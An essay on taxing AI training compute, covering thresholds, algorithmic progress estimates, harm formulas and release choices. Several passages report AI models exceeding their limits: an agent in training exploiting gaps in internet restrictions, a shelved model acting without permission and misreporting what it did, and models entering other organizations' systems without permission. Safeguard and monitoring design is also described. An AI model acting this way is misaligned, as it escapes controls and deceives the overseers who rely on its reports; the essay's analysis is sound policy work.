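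Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming much riskier than earlier models. She also points out that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total, and would then face only the general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Two language models with biological abilities, Galactica-120B and a small Llama model adapted for proteins, probably fell outside the biological rule.

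A compute tax would undercharge models that can do great harm with little compute. Suppose the rate is 10 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that a developer owes $10 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer of a biological model the size of xTrimoPGLM would owe $60,000. If that model could do as much harm as the larger one, its harm per FLOP would be 167 times higher, and the tax would be far too low to discourage anyone. Multiplying the general rate by 167 would fix this, but developers would then owe $1.67 billion for every language model run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A separate rate for biological models would be better, provided officials could decide which models it covered.

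### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the same year, and GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. The exact compute figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

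According to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until about September 2024. They then found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra post-training began to improve performance much more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training produce the same result as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind.

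A 10 percent tax on those amounts would come to $20.2 million for the old recipe and $2.2 million for the new one, so the developer using the old recipe would pay about nine times as much tax for an equally capable model. The comparison also weakens a prediction Heim and Koessler made before reasoning models appeared, that post-training wouldn't let smaller models overtake much larger ones.

GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models.

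Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI ran so many experiments. Epoch AI also expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the available compute, and further scaling would then require more compute overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

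### Who knows the number

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders lack the figures to check that prediction. A comment in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, whose developers keep the details private, and especially for recent ones. Bornstein and Bedi's figure of close to 10²⁷ FLOP describes the most advanced models of early 2026 in general, so a tax office couldn't use it to bill any one company.

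A compute tax would therefore depend on developers reporting their own totals, under penalty of law, and the reports would have to be much more exact than a threshold requires. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one that used 6 × 10²⁶ are both well over the European and state thresholds, so a regulator enforcing those thresholds doesn't need to distinguish between them. Under a tax of 10 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the first would owe $30 million and the second $60 million.

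Cloud companies could check many of these reports, as Heim and Koessler suggest. That works less well when the developer owns the data center, as Google does, because the same company would both report the compute and confirm it. The tax office would also need to settle questions that Epoch AI finds hard even to define, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that generated its training data.

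## How algorithmic progress changes what a FLOP buys

A FLOP yields more capability each year because developers find better training methods and prepare better data. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by between half and nine-tenths every year. At a fixed rate per FLOP, the tax on that capability falls just as fast, even if the tax office counts every FLOP exactly.

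### Effective compute

Researchers keep track of this with a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, defines it as the physical FLOP in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods:

E = A × C,

where C is physical FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in a base year. Suppose this year's methods need only a fifth of the compute that the base year's methods did. Then A is 5, and a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶. It should produce a model about as capable as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP did in the base year. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because A includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

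To estimate how fast A grows, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. One approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a few models qualify, so the line can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

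The other approach fits a formula to all the models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b,

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and capability stays the same, ln C must fall by 0.297/0.168, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

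e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very sensitive to k, because if compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the progress. Using one Llama family at a time gives yearly gains of 4, 5 or 20 times. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times.

### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate is older and lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a little under a threefold improvement a year, which people usually round to three. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning techniques that made GPT-5 so capable for the compute used to train it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found nearly the same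 pace for programs that recognize images, with effective compute doubling about every nine months.

At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training and uses the line-drawing approach. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The median of these lines is 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment is about 60. For the following year, the author expected 20 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

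Part of the gap between 6 and 60 arises because the researchers followed different models. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can match an existing capability at low cost. The most capable model at each date is rarely the most economical, because frontier companies prioritize capability over low cost. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their estimate rose from 6 to 9. Catch-up progress is the more relevant measure for a tax meant to make a known dangerous capability expensive.

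All these estimates share some weaknesses. Recent compute figures are scarce, and some developers train their models to do well on the tests used to measure capability, which makes progress look faster. The 2024 paper's estimate also depends on the assumption that every lab's methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the paper's growth rate as much as nine times too high, and Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, counting all kinds of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He says he might give a different number on another day.

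*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer and much lower estimate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, by pooling four earlier ones. The one Tadepalli trusts most is for running models rather than training them. It is based on falling prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and implies that the compute needed to reach a given score on hard science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year.

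### Progress that depends on size

Most of these figures assume that better methods help large and small runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions each saved less than half the compute. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its savings grew as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

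Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the size of runs common in 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes that help large runs most, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, produced 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over roughly the same period might be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain hardware would have made in a decade under Moore's law, doubling every two years.

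Their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolate to runs at least ten thousand times larger. They also leave out post-training and did no experiments on data, which may account for much of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post from September 2026, compares improvements in model design from GPT-2 onward with improvements in public training data. On a reading the post describes as naive, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from the data.

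Other evidence suggests that smaller models have gained a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Some of that drop probably came from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute.

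Efficiency also varies widely among models of about the same age. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range got 41 times as much from their compute as models near the bottom. A tax office therefore couldn't use the average value of A in a given year to work out how much capability a particular developer got from each FLOP.

### What happens to a fixed rate

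Suppose the tax is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce. A developer who trains a model with that capability owes $100 million. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after n years the capability takes 10²⁶/gⁿ FLOP and the tax on it is

$100 million / gⁿ.

To keep the charge at $100 million, the rate per 10¹⁸ FLOP would have to rise to gⁿ dollars. Here are both figures after three years:

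| Source of estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Tax at the old rate | Rate that keeps the tax at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | $10.8 million | $9 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | $6.4 million | $16 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | $3.7 million | $27 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | $0.46 million | $216 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | $0.1 million | $1,000 |
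| MIRI, median | 16× | $24,000 | $4,096 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | $463 | $216,000 |

The last two rows extrapolate a short and unusual period to three years, so they are best read as showing how wide the range is. But even the slowest estimated rate of progress removes nearly nine-tenths of the tax.

If a capability stays equally dangerous, harm per FLOP rises as fast as efficiency does. On the straight-line assumptions used earlier, a tax rate that was right at the start and never changed would achieve 56 percent of the possible gain after one year of threefold annual progress and 7 percent after three years. With sixfold annual progress, those figures would be 31 percent and 1 percent. A carbon tax needs to rise by only about 2 percent a year to keep up with the social cost of carbon. A compute tax would have to rise by nearly 10 percent a month to keep up with threefold annual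 progress, and by 16 percent a month to keep up with sixfold.

Picking the wrong growth rate would also cause large errors in the tax. If whoever revised the tax assumed threefold annual progress when it was actually tenfold, the tax would be 37 times too low after three years. The opposite mistake would make it 37 times too high.

Measured algorithmic progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model works on each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, even though nobody invents anything new during the series. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth relative to those is zero. An official who tied the tax to efficiency would therefore have to choose a reference method, and that choice alone could decide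 whether the tax rate went up.

Raising the rate also makes it more expensive to train harmless models, such as a hospital's. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million, or 70 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would more than double the cost of computing, and a tax of $27 would make it nearly 40 times as expensive.

### Cheaper hardware

Chips also do more computation per dollar over time, which affects a tax per FLOP differently from a tax on spending. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides from a talk at Anthropic, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the previous decade. Spending grew about threefold a year, and the amount of computation each dollar bought grew about 1.3-fold.

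A tax per FLOP doesn't depend on what the FLOP cost. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, the tax on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP stays at $100 million, but the cost of renting the chips for it falls from $70 million to about $32 million in three years. The tax goes from 1.4 times the rental cost to more than 3 times, so the same rate discourages computing more as time passes.

A tax on spending shrinks for two reasons at once. Take a tax of 10 percent on the cost of training, which would charge $7 million for the original $70 million run. After three years of threefold progress in methods and 1.3-fold progress in hardware, the same capability costs

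$70 million / (3 × 1.3)³ = $1.2 million,

and the tax on it is about $118,000. To keep the charge at $7 million, the tax would have to rise from 10 percent to nearly 600 percent. A charge per FLOP is better here, because its rate only has to keep up with progress in methods.

### Rewarding companies for using fewer FLOP

So far, progress has happened at its own pace whatever the tax. But when an input becomes more expensive, firms look harder for ways to use less of it, and economists call the resulting inventions induced innovation. With fuel, this is one of the best effects a tax can have. Suppose a fuel tax leads a carmaker to design an engine that goes twice as far on a gallon. A driver who covers the same distance emits half as much carbon dioxide. If other carmakers copy the engine, emissions fall even in countries that don't tax fuel. (Some of the saving disappears, because driving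 is now cheaper and people do more of it.)

With compute, the same response can leave the harm unchanged. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP does $500 million of expected harm, or $5 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The $1 tax prompts its developer to find a method that produces an equally capable model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the earlier accounting, using less compute appears to remove $400 million of harm, but the rise in harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP from $5 to $25 adds it back. The developer's tax falls from $100 million to $20 million, while the expected harm is still $500 million.

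The risk could even rise, because other people can use the FLOP-saving method. Renting the chips for the new run costs $14 million instead of $70 million, so more developers can afford it. Some of them will be in countries without the tax, and some will be less careful than the developer who paid for the research. The method therefore spreads the dangerous capability, whereas a fuel-saving engine reduces emissions elsewhere as it spreads.

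Bornstein and Bedi want this saving in FLOP, because their cap-and-trade plan is meant to cut emissions and help smaller developers. The plan caps only inference, because they think a cap on training would damage research. A government would issue free permits each year, and small, efficient firms could sell their spares.

They support the plan with a short proof. A company chooses how many FLOP, x, to use. More FLOP reduce its model's errors, which they write as x^(−k), and each FLOP costs a. The company therefore makes −x^(−k) − ax as large as possible, which gives

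x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

A permit price of b per FLOP raises the cost of each FLOP from a to a + b, so x* falls. If k is 1 and b equals a, the company uses 29 percent fewer FLOP.

The proof holds the company's methods fixed, so its model gets somewhat worse. That isn't the growth through efficiency that Bornstein and Bedi hope for, although for severe risk it would be the useful part. To include efficiency, replace x in the error term with effective compute, Ax. The company's best choice is then

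Ax* = (kA/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Effective compute depends only on (a + b)/A, the price of one effective FLOP. If permits double the cost of a FLOP and the company responds by doubling its efficiency, it uses half as many FLOP and its effective compute is unchanged. For Bornstein and Bedi, this is a success because customers get the same service for half the electricity. But a government worried about capability has gained nothing, and others can now copy the cheaper method. The same algebra applies to a tax on training.

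Tadepalli goes further and suggests that a government wanting to slow AI should consider slowing efficiency gains. In his model, AI systems that do AI research speed up progress only if they can do more of the work and each unit of compute supports more of them. Otherwise, a fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly across the tasks. Efficiency is the tighter of these two limits in 80 percent of his simulations. In his central case, lowering the return on research into efficiency by about 6 percent would be enough to stop progress from being self-reinforcing. He warns that this is unusually speculative for economics, and his model leaves out the compute used for training and experiments. But if he is right, a tax that rewards companies for making their models cheaper to run encourages the efficiency gains that a government trying to slow AI should discourage.

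### What DeepSeek shows

The usual evidence on whether a compute tax would induce much innovation comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that the resulting shortage pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek combined mixture-of-experts with a way of compressing the information a model stores as it reads. Bornstein and Bedi consider the resulting models as good as frontier models, at a fraction of the cost. They conclude that incentives much milder than the export limits could push the whole industry to use compute more efficiently.

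The shortage may not explain much of this. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out that if methods improve several times over each year, a company that trains a model a few months after its rivals needs less compute anyway. He thinks it is even less surprising how quickly DeepSeek approached OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. In that case, DeepSeek would partly show capability spreading cheaply from an expensive model, rather than a shortage producing new ideas.

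The comparison by Mertens and colleagues also gives no sign that DeepSeek, which faced a chip shortage, was unusually efficient. Allowing for the date and size of its models, DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did. All ten major developers did better than the small ones, and Microsoft, which had no trouble buying chips, got 60.5 times as much. (Microsoft's figure may overstate its efficiency, because its small Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, and the compute used to make that data usually goes uncounted.) The comparison uses a single test, and its measure of compute doesn't capture reasoning training well, so it can't rule out that the shortage had a large effect on DeepSeek's later work.

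Under an export ban, a company that can't get more chips at any price has to make better use of the ones it has, whereas a taxed company can pay the tax and keep computing as before. Developers also already have a reason to economize, because every FLOP costs money. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold without any permit scheme, though they think existing incentives are too weak. If computing costs 70 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tax of 7 cents on that amount increases the money saved by avoiding each FLOP by 10 percent, while a tax of $1 makes it nearly two and a half times as large. A small tax probably wouldn't change the direction of research much. A large one might, but DeepSeek's experience doesn't settle how much.

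### Bigger runs at the frontier

Frontier AI companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models rather than to cut costs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, even as methods improved. If a frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that growth continues, a frontier run three years from now will take 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the tax on that run will be $12.5 billion. Over the same three years, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the tax on training a model as capable as today's frontier models will fall from $100 million to $3.7 million.

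So a tax could still slow the frontier after it had stopped protecting against older capabilities. The best support for this comes from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best model in their first year of data and GPT-4.5, and that growth alone could account for the whole improvement between the two models. But their data end in March 2025, before GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was probably less training compute. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the following year without much growth in training compute, and suspects better data is the reason.

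Large runs may also be necessary for finding better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some inventions show modest gains in small experiments and large gains only at scale, so limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. The Epoch AI essay also describes the reverse problem, in which ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. In both cases, researchers need expensive experiments to tell which ideas are good. A tax on those experiments would make efficient methods more valuable but harder to discover, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

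A rough calculation shows how much time the tax might buy. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, and the $1 tax raises the cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP from 70 cents to $1.70. The developer can then afford 41 percent as many FLOP. If its compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it reaches any given level about

ln(1.70/0.70) / ln 15 = 0.33 years

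later than it would have without the tax. That is a delay of four months, or three if efficiency grows sixfold. It would be shorter if the developer raised more money to cover the tax, and longer if investors saw the tax and put in less.

Developers behind the frontier would not be delayed for long. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that compute thresholds will have to keep falling as methods improve, and that dangerous training runs will eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a year performs about 10²² FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over eight years. At sixfold it would take about five years, and at twentyfold about three, if progress continued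 that far. The tax on that training run, at the original rate, would then be $10,000, and to collect it the tax office would have to find a single chip.

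## Why equal capability does not mean equal harm

Two models with the same training compute and abilities can differ greatly in the harm they are likely to do. Harm also depends on who can use a model, what its safeguards block, what systems it can access, what people use it for, and how well potential victims are protected. A tax per FLOP does not vary with any of these factors.

For deliberate misuse, a simple formula separates the causes:

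expected harm = n × a × u × v × L.

Here n is the number of people who can use the model, a is the fraction of them who try to do something disastrous with it, and u is the fraction of those attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. v is the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds against society's defenses, and L is the loss if it does. A more capable model mainly raises v and L, while the way the developer releases it mainly determines n, a and u.

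Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could help someone cause a $100 billion loss, and 1 percent of unblocked attempts would succeed. The developer could let only vetted people use it, offer it to everyone with safeguards, or publish its weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. With invented numbers:

| Release | Users | Expected attempts | Attempts that safeguards miss | Expected harm | Harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
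|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users, no safeguards | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100% | $100,000 | $0.001 |
| Everyone, with safeguards | 10 million | 10 | 1% | $100 million | $1 |
| Published weights | 10 million | 10 | 100% | $10 billion | $100 |

At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the developer owes $100 million in tax in all three cases. That equals the harm from the release with safeguards, but it is 1,000 times the harm from the vetted release and a hundredth of the harm from publishing the weights. The vetted release is this safe only if the weights stay secure. A 1 percent chance that somebody steals and publishes them would add $100 million of expected harm, far more than the vetted users are likely to cause.

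### One model, two releases

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights, so their training compute was the same. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and at its release only certain US organizations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

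Fable's safeguards against hacking work in two steps. A detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The safeguards blocked requests so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable did about as well as Opus 4.8 would have. In one of those tests, which uses known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Mythos produced fully working attacks in 222 of 410 attempts with the safeguards off.

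Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they don't prove that u is zero. Fable will still search source code for vulnerabilities for anyone who asks. Anthropic says the safeguards are extremely difficult but possible to get around, and that they also block some harmless requests. Even so, most of the difference between Fable and Mythos comes from software that Anthropic can adjust after training. The screening also uses some compute, so a tax on inference would make Anthropic pay for it.

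Companies change these settings often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it found two new models easier to trick than before and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. This changed u for models that OpenAI had already trained.

Vetting reduces the number of users and changes who they are. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, with an earlier pair of models, Anthropic gave the less restricted one to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Such users are less likely to attack anyone and can use the model to protect others, but they may also be more able to do harm if they choose to. In Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its mistakes more often, while others carried the mistakes forward. Access is therefore more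 useful to experts, whom a vetting program is also likely to approve.

### Published weights, tools and defenses

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model when something goes wrong, but it can't do either for a copy that someone has downloaded. When OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The decision to publish therefore determines much of a model's future harm, and the developer can make that decision months after paying a tax on training.

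Tools matter because a model that can only write text needs a person to act on what it writes, while a model that can run programs and use the internet may not. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models and later resumed it without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A training run without internet access can use as many FLOP as one with it.

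Society's defenses can also change while a model stays the same. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to attack version 147 of the Firefox browser, starting from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found. Firefox's makers fixed those flaws in version 148, so a successful attack now threatens only people who haven't updated, and v in the formula fell for everyone else. Defenders will sometimes need AI to keep up. Anthropic sells a service, powered by Mythos 5.1, that searches customers' programs for flaws and suggests repairs. The computing behind this service probably reduces harm, but a tax per FLOP makes it more expensive.

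### Harm before release

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. OpenAI had already used the compute to train the model when it announced the decision.

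A tax on that compute would have been the same whether OpenAI released the model or not, so it couldn't have affected the decision. Suppose a developer has paid $100 million in training tax on a finished model. Releasing it would earn $300 million and do $500 million of expected harm to others. The developer can't get the $100 million back by holding the model back, so if it cares only about profit, it will release it. A $500 million charge due on release would change its mind. (OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back without any such charge.)

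Even if a developer never releases a model, the model can still do harm and the compute used to train it may still be useful, so there is a case against refunding the tax. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes how models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing during 2026 got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. According to Mint, many of the known cases at OpenAI involved internal models that it never meant to release. A tax on sales to customers would have collected nothing on those models. The incidents are evidence that harm can come before release, but they were far from catastrophic, so they don't indicate how large that harm could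 be.

Developers have changed their risk assessments in response to the incidents. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low", because the incidents made it less certain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, deals separately with risks during research, during use inside the company, and after release.

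This favors charging developers before deployment. Faivre and Cen reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that when harm is hard to reverse, a tax should fall close to the activity that produces it, and they give the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards as an example of irreversible harm.

But developers can be charged early without being charged by the FLOP. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI isolated its development more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before employees could use it. None of these measures would have reduced a tax on compute, and the monitoring would probably have increased it. A compute tax therefore gives developers no reason to adopt them, just as a coal tax gives the mill no reason to buy a filter.

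### What the computing is for

A compute tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP charges $1 million for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, whether the model forecasts storms, finds tumors in medical scans or plans cyberattacks. A carbon tax also charges an ambulance and a speedboat the same amount per tonne, but a tonne from either warms the planet equally. The computation used to train the storm model doesn't do the harm that the compute tax is meant to reduce.

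The harm per FLOP of safety research may be negative. Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $500 million of harm to others, and could reduce that to $300 million by using another 10²⁵ FLOP to test and improve the safeguards. An ideal scheme would pay the developer about $20 per 10¹⁸ FLOP for this work, to match the benefit to others. The tax instead charges $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which adds $10 million to the cost of the work.

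A government could exempt safety research, but it would have to decide what counts. To train the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic used automated systems that generated attacks on them. An inspector who saw only the computation, or even many of the outputs, might think Anthropic was developing attacks. Developers would also have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research, and often they would be partly right. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

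### The first developer and the followers

One objection to taxing AI like carbon is that developers' harms don't add up the way drivers' emissions do. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much climate damage as one. But the first company to reach a new level of capability advances the whole field, and a company that later trains a similar model adds less risk. On this view, charging a developer $1 billion to train something like the original ChatGPT would make little difference to existential risk once much stronger models exist. Harm per FLOP would then depend on how far ahead or behind other developers a company is, which can't be measured by metering its chips.

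The counterargument is that each new holder of a dangerous model is another chance for something to go wrong. Let F be the harm from pushing the field forward, which only the first developer does. Suppose each holder independently has a chance p of causing a disaster that costs L, and that the disaster can happen only once. The first developer adds F + pL, and the kth developer, for k of 2 or more, adds

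pL(1 − p)^(k−1).

If p is 1 percent and L is $10 billion, the first developer adds $100 million in expected harm, the second adds $99 million and the tenth adds $91 million. Later developers are then nearly as interchangeable as drivers emitting carbon dioxide. If p is 30 percent, the figures are $3 billion, $2.1 billion and $121 million, because another developer has probably caused the disaster before the tenth arrives.

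Developers that reach a capability later may also be less careful than the first. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing their weights, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will. After that, each additional developer with the same capability adds little risk, because anyone can already get the model.

Being first can do some good as well as harm. If the leader lets only defenders use its model for a year, so that they can fix vulnerabilities, it may reduce the harm that followers can do.

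The objection is stronger for harm per developer than for harm per FLOP, because followers need less compute. Suppose F is $400 million and the first developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Including the 1 percent chance of disaster, the first developer adds $500 million of harm, or $5 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Three years later, after methods have improved threefold each year, a fourth developer matches the model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It adds $97 million of harm, less than a fifth as much, but that is $26 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first developer's harm per FLOP would exceed the fourth's only if F were more than about $2.5 billion.

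F probably matters most if the main danger is losing control of ever more capable systems, because each advance brings that closer. The number of holders matters more if the main danger is a terrorist using a capability that already exists. Nobody has measured F or p, so it is unclear whether the leader or the followers should pay more, but a flat rate would be right only by coincidence.

### How much a flat rate could achieve

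The earlier formula, 1/(1 + CV²), gives the share of the ideal gain that a flat tax achieves. The table below uses three invented distributions of harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP, each averaging $5. The percentages in the second column assume that all users cut back by the same amount when the tax rises by a dollar.

| Illustration | Harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP | CV | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, similar safeguards | 50% do $3, 50% do $7 | 0.4 | 86% |
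| Frontier models, very different safeguards | 80% do $1, 20% do $21 | 1.6 | 28% |
| All AI computing | 99% do $0, 1% do $500 | 9.9 | 1% |

The best flat rate is $5 in every case, so a government that knew only the average couldn't tell whether the tax would work well or barely work. A tax limited to frontier models does better than a tax on all computing because it leaves out most of the harmless users. But if frontier developers differ widely in their safeguards, nearly three-quarters of the possible gain is still lost.

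A flat tax achieves less of the ideal gain when some users do safety research. In the middle illustration, suppose an eighth of the users who do $1 of harm (10 percent of all users) instead do safety work that prevents $20 of harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The best flat rate falls from $5 to $2.90, and its share of the ideal gain falls from 28 to about 7 percent. The share also falls when the more harmful users are harder to deter. If nobody does safety work but the $1 users respond three times as strongly to the tax as the $21 users, the share falls from 28 to 18 percent.

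Because the formula treats each user's harm as fixed, all these shares are too high if developers can easily improve their safeguards.

### The missing data

To estimate the real distribution, a government would need to know how much compute each project used and what it was for. It would also need tests of each model's dangerous skills with safeguards on and off, the number of users, the number of copies outside the developer's control, and the tools each model has access to. Finally, it would need reports of misuse and near misses, along with the total hours of use, because ten near misses in a thousand hours is a much higher rate than ten in a billion.

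Tests of general ability wouldn't be enough to estimate how much harm a model could do. Two Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, scored 162.0 and 160.7 on the company's overall index, a difference well within the margin of error. But in a test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, while Opus 5 got it on 4.

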